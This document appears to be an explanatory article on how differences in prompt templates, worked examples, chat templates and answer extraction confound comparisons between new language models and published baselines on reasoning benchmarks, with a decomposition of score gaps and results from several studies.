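# Prompt differences as a confound when new AI models are compared with published baselines on reasoning benchmarks

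## How a difference in prompts can look like a difference between models

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions that take some working out and have known answers. For instance, GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Researchers give the questions to a language model and report the percentage it answers correctly as its score.

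Developers who release a new model usually print the scores of earlier models beside its own for comparison. They often copy those scores from a paper, a leaderboard or another company's document instead of measuring them. A score reused in this way is a *published baseline*. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods document for its model Gemini 3.5 Flash, states that the figures for rival models are the ones their developers reported, unless a note says otherwise, while Google computed many of the Gemini figures itself. Copying scores saves money, since a thorough run of a modern test suite for AI agents can cost more than $100,000, according to Lambert's *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models.

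Two teams can use different prompts to ask their models the same questions, and the prompt affects the score.

### From a question to a score

To test a model on a GPQA Diamond question, an evaluator first places the question in a *prompt template*, the fixed text that surrounds every question on the benchmark. The template contains the instructions and sets the layout of the answer options. It may also include a few solved examples, which is called *few-shot* prompting; prompting without examples is *zero-shot*. A template that also asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering is a *chain-of-thought prompt*. If the model is a chatbot, software then adds the *chat template*, the special markers used around user and assistant messages in the model's training.

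The model then writes a reply. A token limit caps its length (a token is a word or a piece of one), and sampling settings such as the temperature control how random the choice of each token is. In the next step, *answer extraction*, a program searches the reply for the final answer, often by looking for a set phrase followed by a letter. The program compares that answer with the answer key, and the score is the average over all questions. The *evaluation protocol* is everything in this process except the model and the questions.

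Teams make different choices even for a benchmark this simple. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found four different templates in four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond. Two of the templates include an instruction to think step by step, and two do not. Two require a last line in the exact format "Answer:" followed by the letter, while another only requires the final answer to be one of the four letters. The programs' default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. A paper could use any of the four programs and accurately report the result as a zero-shot score on GPQA Diamond.

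Some prompting choices have little to do with reasoning. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the extraction program does not recognise its format. Lambert cites a survey of prompting in which mismatched formatting lowered a model's score from 60% to nearly zero, and concludes that a score reflects the whole system, of which the model is one part.

### Splitting a reported gap

A *confound* is a factor that changes along with the factor being studied, so that it's unclear which one produced the result. For example, a hospital might compare this year's patients, who got a new drug, with last year's patients, who got the old drug and had different nurses. The nurses are a confound. When a new model is compared with a published baseline, the prompt may differ as well as the model, which would make the prompt a confound.

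A little notation makes the problem exact. Write $S(m,p)$ for the score of model $m$ under prompt $p$, and suppose for now that the rest of the evaluation protocol stays the same. The authors of a new model $A$ run it under prompt $p_1$. An earlier paper ran model $B$ under prompt $p_2$. The reported gap is $S(A,p_1)-S(B,p_2)$. Subtracting and adding $S(A,p_2)$, the score the new model would have got under the old prompt, gives

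$$
S(A,p_1)-S(B,p_2)=\underbrace{\big[S(A,p_2)-S(B,p_2)\big]}_{\text{matched gap}}+\underbrace{\big[S(A,p_1)-S(A,p_2)\big]}_{\text{prompt effect}}
$$

The matched gap is the difference in scores that a *matched comparison* would find, with both models under the same protocol. The prompt effect is how much the new model's score changes because of the prompt alone. The paper reports the sum of the two, but a reader who wants to know which model is better needs the matched gap.

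The two printed scores are not enough to separate the prompt effect from the matched gap, because both depend on $S(A,p_2)$, the new model's score under the old prompt, which nobody has measured. Suppose the new model scores 70 and the published baseline is 65. If the new model would also score 70 under the old prompt, the whole 5-point difference is a matched gap. If it would score 60, it trails the old model by 5 points under the old prompt, and a 10-point prompt effect hides this. The table would be the same in both cases. More questions or repeated runs would make the 70 and the 65 more precise, but separating the two parts requires a third score.

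That third score could also be $S(B,p_1)$, the old model under the new prompt. The reported gap then splits along a different route, into the matched gap under $p_1$ plus the prompt effect on $B$:

$$
S(A,p_1)-S(B,p_2)=\big[S(A,p_1)-S(B,p_1)\big]+\big[S(B,p_1)-S(B,p_2)\big]
$$

One might hope that the two routes lead to the same matched gap. They do only if the change of prompt is worth the same number of points to both models. The *interaction* between model and prompt measures the failure of that condition. It is the matched gap under $p_1$ minus the matched gap under $p_2$:

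$$
I=\big[S(A,p_1)-S(B,p_1)\big]-\big[S(A,p_2)-S(B,p_2)\big]
$$

Rearranging the four terms shows that $I$ is also the prompt effect on $A$ minus the prompt effect on $B$. If the interaction is zero, the prompt effect is the same for both models, so somebody could measure it once, on whichever model is cheaper to run, and subtract it. If the interaction is large, the gap between the models depends heavily on the prompt, and anyone who reports a gap has to name the prompt.

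### A small model that seems to beat a large one

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured all four scores that the formulas require. The models they tested on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, included Qwen3 4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, which is roughly eighteen times as large. The plain prompt below is a zero-shot prompt without a request for reasoning, and the other is a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt.

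| | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 66.2 | +21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 68.5 | +3.8 |
| Matched gap (Qwen3 4B minus Llama 3.3 70B) | −19.8 | −2.3 | +17.5 (interaction) |

If Qwen3 4B were the new model, its developers might run it with a chain-of-thought prompt, get 66.2, and compare that with Llama 3.3 70B's 64.7 on a leaderboard that uses the plain prompt. Their table would show the smaller model ahead by 1.5 points. Both scores would be correct, but the smaller model trails by 19.8 points when both models get the plain prompt and by 2.3 when both get the chain-of-thought prompt.

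Both formulas give the full 1.5-point gap. The first adds the prompt effect of 21.3 on Qwen3 4B to a matched gap of −19.8. The second adds the 3.8 points that Llama 3.3 70B gains to a matched gap of −2.3. The interaction is the difference between the two matched gaps, 17.5 points.

Each score in this example has an error margin of about 3 points, so the apparent lead of 1.5 points and the deficit of 2.3 points are both too small to rank the models. Qwen3 4B is roughly level under the chain-of-thought prompt but far behind under the plain prompt, and the unmatched comparison hides that 19.8-point deficit.

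One reason the same instruction can raise one model's score by 21 points and another's by only 4 is that some models reason without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer, but many wrote out their working anyway. On GSM8K, the share of replies longer than 16 tokens was 0% for some models and 100% for others. In a sample of these longer replies, 63% contained a reasoning step.

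On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long replies given against instructions were correct 38.0% of the time. When Ariel and colleagues forced a direct answer to the same questions, by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off 16 tokens later, accuracy fell to 17.7%. With a chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 46.9%. A model that reasons without being asked therefore gets much of the benefit under the plain prompt, so switching to a chain-of-thought prompt improves its score less. Something like this would explain the table above if Llama 3.3 70B often reasoned under the plain prompt and Qwen3 4B seldom did, but for that pair it is a guess.

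A standard correction for the prompt is also difficult because which of two models gains more from a chain-of-thought prompt can depend on how the direct answer is obtained. The sign of the interaction $I$ indicates which model gains more. When Ariel and colleagues replaced the requested direct answer with the forced one, that sign flipped for 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. A results table could describe both versions of $p_2$ as "direct answer, no chain of thought". Of 20 published comparisons that the team examined, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

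Solved examples in the prompt can produce an interaction just as large and reverse the order of the models. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) ran Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on 2,365 school science questions from the benchmark ARC-Easy, averaging each score over 16 combinations of instruction wording and option order. Qwen2-1.5B trailed by 3.8 points with no examples but led by 16.6 with two, an interaction of 20.4 points. Nearly all of this came from Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 67.7%, while that of Qwen2-1.5B hardly moved. The drop was due to the layout of the examples. When Li and Ni supplied the same two examples as earlier turns of a chat instead of as text above the question, the two-shot accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, measured with the options in their original order, rose from 67% to 89%.

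Averaging over the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, which does not describe the gap in either setting. Li and Ni define the gap separately for each number of examples and name a winner only where the settings agree. Of 270 comparisons between pairs of models on four benchmarks, 221 had the same clear winner with and without examples, and 16 had a clear reversal. Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16 reversals, so large interactions may well be limited to a few models, but a reader of a results table cannot tell whether it includes one of them.

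### Which way the bias runs

There is good reason to expect prompt differences to favour the new model, which would make unmatched comparisons unfair as well as noisy. Its developers have worked with it for months and know which formats it handles well. They have probably also tried several prompts on the benchmark and kept the best. The baseline score comes from whatever prompt somebody else happened to use.

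This follows from picking the maximum and doesn't require cheating. Suppose researchers try several prompts on $A$ and report the highest score, which came from $p_1$. If $p_2$ was one of the prompts they tried, the prompt effect $S(A,p_1)-S(A,p_2)$ cannot be negative, since $p_1$ scored at least as well. Even if the prompts are equally good in the long run, chance will make one score highest in a single round of testing, and that score will be a little above its long-run average.

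Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how choosing the best prompt affects a public ranking. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and clustering, with about 40 reasonable prompts on each of 11 tasks. When one model, bge-large, got its best prompt on every task and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Most of the six models also had published scores above the median for reasonable prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that a well-meaning developer can cause this just by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. The models were small and did no reasoning, so the effect may differ in size on reasoning benchmarks, but it should still occur there because it depends only on somebody choosing the best of several scores.

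Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers claiming that reinforcement learning, meaning further training that rewards a model for its answers, had improved a model's reasoning. Most of the papers gave the original model a score well below the one in its official release or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few, even the model with the further training scored lower than the original model did in those other sources. Chandak and his colleagues suspect that the low scores came from wrong answer formats, unreliable answer extraction, poor sampling settings and token limits, and a lack of examples in the prompt. If the training mainly taught the model to cope with the evaluation format, a better prompt would have achieved the same without training.

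Chandak and colleagues' argument has a gap, however. They compare a trained model's score from one protocol with an untrained model's score from another, which is itself an unmatched comparison. They concede that this is not entirely fair when one side had examples and the other had none. A better protocol might have raised the trained model's score too. If it raised both scores by the same amount, the interaction in the decomposition would be zero and the claimed improvement would remain. The low baselines are a strong reason to doubt the claims, but refuting them would require running the trained and untrained models under the same good prompt.

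The bias can also run against the new model. If the prompts in the MMLU-Pro example were swapped, Qwen3 4B would score 44.9 with the plain prompt, and the published figure for Llama 3.3 70B would be the 68.5 it reached with chain of thought. The small model would appear to trail by 23.6 points, a larger deficit than under either shared prompt. The prompt effect would be −21.3 points.

This happens most easily when a careful outside group, such as a university lab, runs its own model with the default template of a public program and compares the result with a score that a large company obtained with its own set-up. According to Lambert, the big laboratories use custom prompts for important benchmarks and often do not disclose the format. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that a standardised set-up makes it easier to attribute a difference in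 scores to the models, but can understate what a model can do if it lacks features the model depends on. Old default prompts can also make a baseline too low. Several of the embedding models that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested had published scores on some tasks near the bottom of the range that reasonable prompts gave, so anyone copying those scores would have got a baseline that was too easy to beat.

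So the direction of the bias depends on who put more effort into *elicitation*, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. In its document, Google makes a small attempt to be generous to three rival models by reporting, by default, the scores they obtained at their maximum reasoning settings.

### How much to worry

Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the GPQA Diamond score that the developer had published, or in one case endorsed, with the score from its own runs. No difference was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and the two scores for GPT-5 were 85.7 and 84.5. These results suggest that the developers' scores are not grossly inflated. However, the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a real prompt effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed, and it could matter when models have similar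 scores.

*Reasoning models* should be less affected by the confound in the MMLU-Pro example, because developers train them to reason at length whether or not the prompt asks them to think step by step. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on the reasoning model gpt-oss and got average GPQA Diamond scores from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up also vary this much. It concludes that the prompt now typically matters little for such models on simple benchmarks.

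Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, are more pessimistic. They found that a single change to the prompt that kept its meaning, such as a typo or extra spaces, altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, and that commercial frontier models were susceptible too. But they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and asked for only the answer letter on multiple-choice questions, and many of their changes damaged the text of the question itself. More reasoning apparently doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Brittlebench* reports that the variability persisted across reasoning settings. The kind of change may explain part of the disagreement, because Epoch AI varied the prompt template and the temperature but left the questions intact.

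The effects can be bigger when a model has to work through a task in many steps than on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. In these tasks, the prompt is only one part of an *agent harness*, which also includes the tools, the memory and the control logic around the model. The algebra is the same, with $p$ standing for the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

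## Which prompt choices change scores on reasoning benchmarks

The choices in a prompt template affect scores by very different amounts. Asking a model to reason before answering can raise its score by dozens of points, while wording the instruction more politely usually doesn't change the average score.

### Asking for reasoning before the answer

In early 2022, the usual few-shot prompt for a maths benchmark gave the model example questions, each followed by a bare answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used eight examples with the working written out between the question and the answer. This raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not improve, because the working they wrote was fluent but illogical.

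A model writes one token at a time, with all earlier tokens as input, so writing out steps lets it build on intermediate results. Wei and colleagues used GSM8K to test some other explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting raises scores. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no content, it scored about the same as when it gave only the answer. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, and writing only an equation first helped little. The gain seems to come from useful steps written before the answer.

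In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues got much of the same effect without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model reason, and then sent a second prompt to get the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. With eight worked examples instead, the GSM8K score was 48.7%, and adding that sentence to each example raised it to 51.5%. Depending on the prompt, a 2022 paper could therefore have reported a GSM8K score anywhere from 10.4% to 51.5% for the same model.

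The exact wording of the request mattered too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that the same model scored 57.5% on MultiArith when the added sentence was "Let's think", and 82.0% with a longer sentence found by automatic search.

The benefit of written reasoning depends on the task. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on commonsense questions, and the score on one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 papers and concludes that written reasoning helps most on tasks with a strong symbolic structure or many parts to combine. In several other settings, direct answers did about as well.

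By 2024, the gain from asking models to reason was hard to reproduce at anything like its original size. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a replication in which the largest gain on any benchmark, with all models combined, was 2.78 points. This was on the arithmetic benchmark NumGLUE and was not statistically significant. If models already reason without being asked, that would explain part of the smaller effect, but probably not all of it, because accuracy hardly changed even where the request turned short replies into long ones.

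### Five prompts on seven benchmarks

The MMLU-Pro scores for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B came from an experiment in which Aali and colleagues ran six models on seven benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical ones) with five prompting methods. They used a temperature of 0 and a single run for each score.

The plain prompt came from HELM, an evaluation framework with a public leaderboard, and had neither examples nor a request for reasoning. The restructured prompt kept HELM's instruction but laid it out with DSPy, a library that builds prompts from standard parts. The chain-of-thought prompt added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The last two prompts came from optimisers, programs that search for high-scoring prompts. BFRS collects questions that the model has already answered correctly, tries random sets of up to three of them as examples, and keeps the set that does best on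 separate validation questions. MIPROv2 searches over rewritten instructions as well as examples. Neither program had access to the test questions, and HELM scored all replies the same way.

| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | Plain | Restructured | Chain-of-thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
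| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

Restructuring the prompt raised the average score across all six models from 60.5% to 61.4%. Adding a request for reasoning raised it to 66.2%, and optimising the prompt raised it only to about 66.3%, so most of the gain came from one added instruction. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with the plain prompt, 68.5% with the chain-of-thought prompt and only 56.5% with the prompt optimised by MIPROv2. The optimiser had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, which may explain the drop.

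Because the gains were uneven, the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the plain prompt and trailed by 2.2 with the best prompts, but each score has an error margin of about 3 points. The reversal was clearer on GSM8K, where GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 2.9 points with the plain prompt and led by 6.5 with the best prompts. On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate medical values from patient notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o3 Mini by 13 points with the plain prompt and matched it with the best prompts.

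The only reasoning model in the experiment, o3 Mini, had the smallest average change in score. Its score was slightly lower with the request for reasoning than with the restructured prompt. But on GPQA, it rose from 57.6% with the plain prompt to 66.6% with the restructured one. Neither of those prompts asked for reasoning, so something else must have caused the increase, perhaps the answer format.

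### Solved examples

Early work on few-shot prompts found that the order of the examples could greatly affect accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, from 54.3% to 93.4%. In their own arithmetic tests, however, order made little difference, and chain-of-thought examples beat examples that gave only answers by a wide margin, regardless of who wrote the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues also got similar scores on MultiArith, 89.2% and 90.5%, from two different halves of the same eight examples.

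Worked examples in the prompt now lower some models' scores. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8% when the prompt contained only the question, and at most 74.2% with randomly chosen worked examples from the benchmark's training set. It scored 86.1% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

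The style of the examples seems to be the problem. When Pushkin and colleagues replaced the benchmark's solutions with correct ones that Mathstral had written, the score recovered to between 81.6% and 83.6%. They attribute the lower scores to the model having to imitate an unfamiliar style while it solves the problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, still needed some guidance. It scored 67.3% with the question alone, up to 80.3% with examples from the training set, and 81.4% with the step-by-step request. In one reply without guidance, it began with the wrong answer of 16 litres, calculated the correct 15, and then went back to 16.

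Mathstral's official GSM8K score, from a prompt with worked examples, is 77.1%, but the model scores 83.8% when the prompt contains only the question. A new model that scored 80% would therefore beat the published baseline even though Mathstral can score higher.

Examples that show only the answer, by contrast, lead the model to answer without reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with bare answers before each GSM8K question, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points. When they forced the model to answer directly, with no chance to reason, accuracy was 2.87 points higher with the same five examples than without them. The examples apparently helped a little, but they also suppressed reasoning that would have helped more. The layout of the examples can matter as well, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B in Li and Ni's experiment.

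### The chat template

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on conversations formatted with its chat template. A question without the template is therefore not in the format the model learned to answer.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested small open reasoning models with three prompt formats: a maths-specific instruction inside the model's own chat template, the template without the instruction, and the question alone. The models did best with both the instruction and the template. Leaving out the template consistently lowered scores, particularly for instruction-tuned models.

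Some base models behave in the opposite way. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five maths benchmarks. The "R1 template" in the table describes a conversation with an assistant that puts its reasoning and answer between separate tags. The "Qwen template" uses Qwen's chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Average over five benchmarks (%) | Four worked examples | R1 template | Qwen template | No template |
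|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.7 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.8 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data for the Qwen2.5 base models contained questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question more familiar to these models than one in a template. On 500 competition problems, they gave an answer to every question when no template was used. The Llama and DeepSeek base models gave an answer more often with a suitable template, and without one they more often just continued the text.

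On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% without a template and 0.0% with the R1 template. The zero looks more like a failure to produce an answer the scoring program could find than a loss of mathematical skill. The choice of template greatly affects the improvement that papers report after training a base model with reinforcement learning. A trained model that averaged 45% on the five benchmarks would show a gain of 45 points over the base model with the R1 template, but only 7 over the same model with no template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that the template also had a marked effect on the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Base.

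### Layout and wording

Layout can affect scores even when the instruction and the question stay the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Labelling the options with numbers such as "(1)" instead of letters such as "A:" completely reversed the models' ranking.

The order of the options can matter even more. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had scored 99.6% on it with a zero-shot prompt. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the extraction rule, it scored 10.0%. A model that always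 chose A would have scored 23.8% on the shuffled questions.

Rewording an instruction often changes accuracy on individual questions substantially but has little effect on the average score. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 points, but these changes balanced out across the benchmark. Removing the instruction about the answer format, however, lowered the overall score.

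*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* explains why two prompts with the same meaning can still give different answers. Inside a model, each layer represents the text as a vector $h$. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) studies a bound on how much a rewording can change the log-probability of an answer token $y_t$, which to a first approximation is

$$
|\Delta \log \pi(y_t\mid h)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y_t\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|\Delta h\|
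$$

Here $\|\Delta h\|$ is how far the rewording moves the vector from its original position $h_0$, and the gradient term measures how strongly the answer's probability responds to that move. In the models tested, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the two prompts' vectors grew enough to keep the product well above zero. So the later layers don't necessarily bring the two prompts back to the same answer. The product is only an upper limit, and the actual change may be much smaller.

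Wording matters most when it changes whether the model reasons. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the instruction to give only the final answer. On both maths benchmarks, every model whose share of long replies varied substantially between versions was more accurate when it wrote more of them. On GSM8K, rewording the instruction changed which model gained more from chain of thought in 13% of model pairs, but when a direct answer was forced, it did so in only 1%. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", the models still replied at length a third of the time.

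### How a format mismatch becomes a wrong answer

The solutions that come with GSM8K end with four hash signs and a number, so a simple extraction rule takes the number after the last set of hash signs. If a model ends its reply with "so there are 15 litres of water", the rule finds nothing and the model gets no credit, even if 15 is correct. A program can also pick out the wrong part of a reply. Kojima and colleagues used one that took the first number in the model's final statement, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

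Pushkin and colleagues measured the effect of answer extraction by scoring the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions to GSM8K problems twice. They first applied the hash-sign rule, then sent the model a follow-up prompt asking it to return its final answer as a single number.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Score with the hash-sign rule (%) | Invalid answers under the rule (%) | Score with the follow-up prompt (%) |
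|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

The examples taught the model to write the hash signs, which is why it appears, under the rule, to have learned a great deal of mathematics from them. The follow-up scores show that its solutions got no better and perhaps slightly worse.

Stating the required format in the prompt fixes answer extraction but can lower accuracy. With four examples in the prompt, adding a format instruction raised the score under the extraction rule from 52.8% to 82.5%, while the follow-up score fell from 87.6% to 82.8%. Almost every follow-up answer was valid with or without the instruction, so the instruction apparently made the solutions themselves a little worse.

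The same problem can create or remove an apparent benefit from chain of thought. Kojima and colleagues tried two phrasings of the final-answer prompt on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With one phrasing, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the plainer phrasing "The answer is", it lowered the score from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing would get about half right, so the 12.7% must come mostly from replies that the program could not read as yes or no.

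Recent large models can also fail to follow the required answer format. When Ariel and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters for a direct answer on GSM8K, it left out the required box around the answer in 81% of its replies. They therefore scored the larger models with a more tolerant program that also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters checked a sample of the replies that only the tolerant program had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct.

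Manik and Wang compared strict and lenient answer extraction for Phi-4-Reasoning. On GSM8K with a zero-shot prompt, the model scored 4.2% with strict extraction and 45.4% with lenient extraction. The strict program found no answer in 95.8% of the replies. The 512-token limit probably cut many of them off before the model finished reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the scores were 30.3% and 84.9%, but there the strict program found an answer in every reply, so it must often have extracted a letter that was not the model's final choice. This error is harder to notice than a missing answer. Lenient extraction can also err, by crediting a correct answer that appears somewhere in the reasoning, so Manik and Wang use it only to diagnose failures and not as a replacement score.

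### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

If extraction errors are this large, much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have measured may come from faulty scoring, as Hua and colleagues argue. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, varying the wording, the option labels and the response instructions. They then compared conventional scoring with a judge, a second language model that checks whether a reply means the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge.

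The ranking of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems where the conventional program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation over all seven models was 0.96 without one.

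On multiple-choice questions, however, the conventional method took the answer option that the model rated most probable, whereas the judge scored a written reply. Switching to the judge therefore changed how the model answered as well as how it was scored, so the drop from 28 points to half a point cannot all be due to rigid answer matching.

Scores were still somewhat sensitive to the prompt when the judge graded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, the average rank correlation for the same four models was only 0.50. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for just 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. An average score can therefore stay steady while many individual answers change, as in the test of polite and commanding prompts.

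The 12 templates that Hua and colleagues tested were paraphrases, so their study did not measure the effect of adding a request for reasoning or worked examples. Those effects persist even when answers are extracted reliably. Mathstral lost about 10 points when the prompt contained worked examples, although only 0.6% of its answers were invalid. The reversals between models that Ariel and colleagues found also remained under their tolerant scoring.

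An experiment by Manik and Wang gives a rough idea of how much of a prompt's effect comes from reasoning and how much from format. They gave four models 500 ARC-Challenge questions, once with a prompt that allowed only the answer and once with a prompt that allowed a few short steps followed by the answer on its own line. With strict scoring, the average was 57.9% for the first prompt and 89.3% for the second. When an alternative program extracted the answers from the same replies, the averages were 72.9% and 92.0%. The gain fell from 31 points to 19, so about three-fifths of it remained.

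### Where the prompt still matters

Prompt choice changes scores most when a model does not reason reliably by default and the task needs several steps. In Aali and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points on average from the plain prompt to its best prompt, more than any other model. Gains were smaller on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions where most models already scored above 85%, and on Medec, which asks models to find errors in clinical notes. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues measured a median gain of only 0.7 points from chain of thought.

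Reasoning models, which reason whether or not the prompt asks them to, are much less sensitive to such requests. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The first prompt asked for the answer, the second described an expert LSAT instructor and laid out a method of reasoning, and the third required a single letter and nothing else. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and no model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, an equivalence test also showed that any differences were smaller than 2 points.

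These scores are so close to 100% that a better prompt could barely raise them. The single-letter prompt did not reduce them, although a bad prompt could have done so by a lot. Turning off the thinking phase, by contrast, reduced them by up to 8 points. Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond also found that the prompt had little effect.

The evidence for small reasoning models is weaker. On a 77-question LSAT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. On the larger set it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the 17-point gap on the LSAT was probably due to chance. But its answers varied too much for Ku to rule out differences of 2 points. Small reasoning models are also sensitive to choices other than the request for reasoning, as the effect of the missing chat template and the failures of Phi-4-Reasoning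 show.

Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, it scored 2.7 points higher with a chain-of-thought prompt than when asked for only the answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer directly. When asked for only the answer, it still replied at length to 79% of the questions. A published "non-reasoning" score for such a model could therefore include a good deal of reasoning. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models, which makes a true direct answer harder to obtain.

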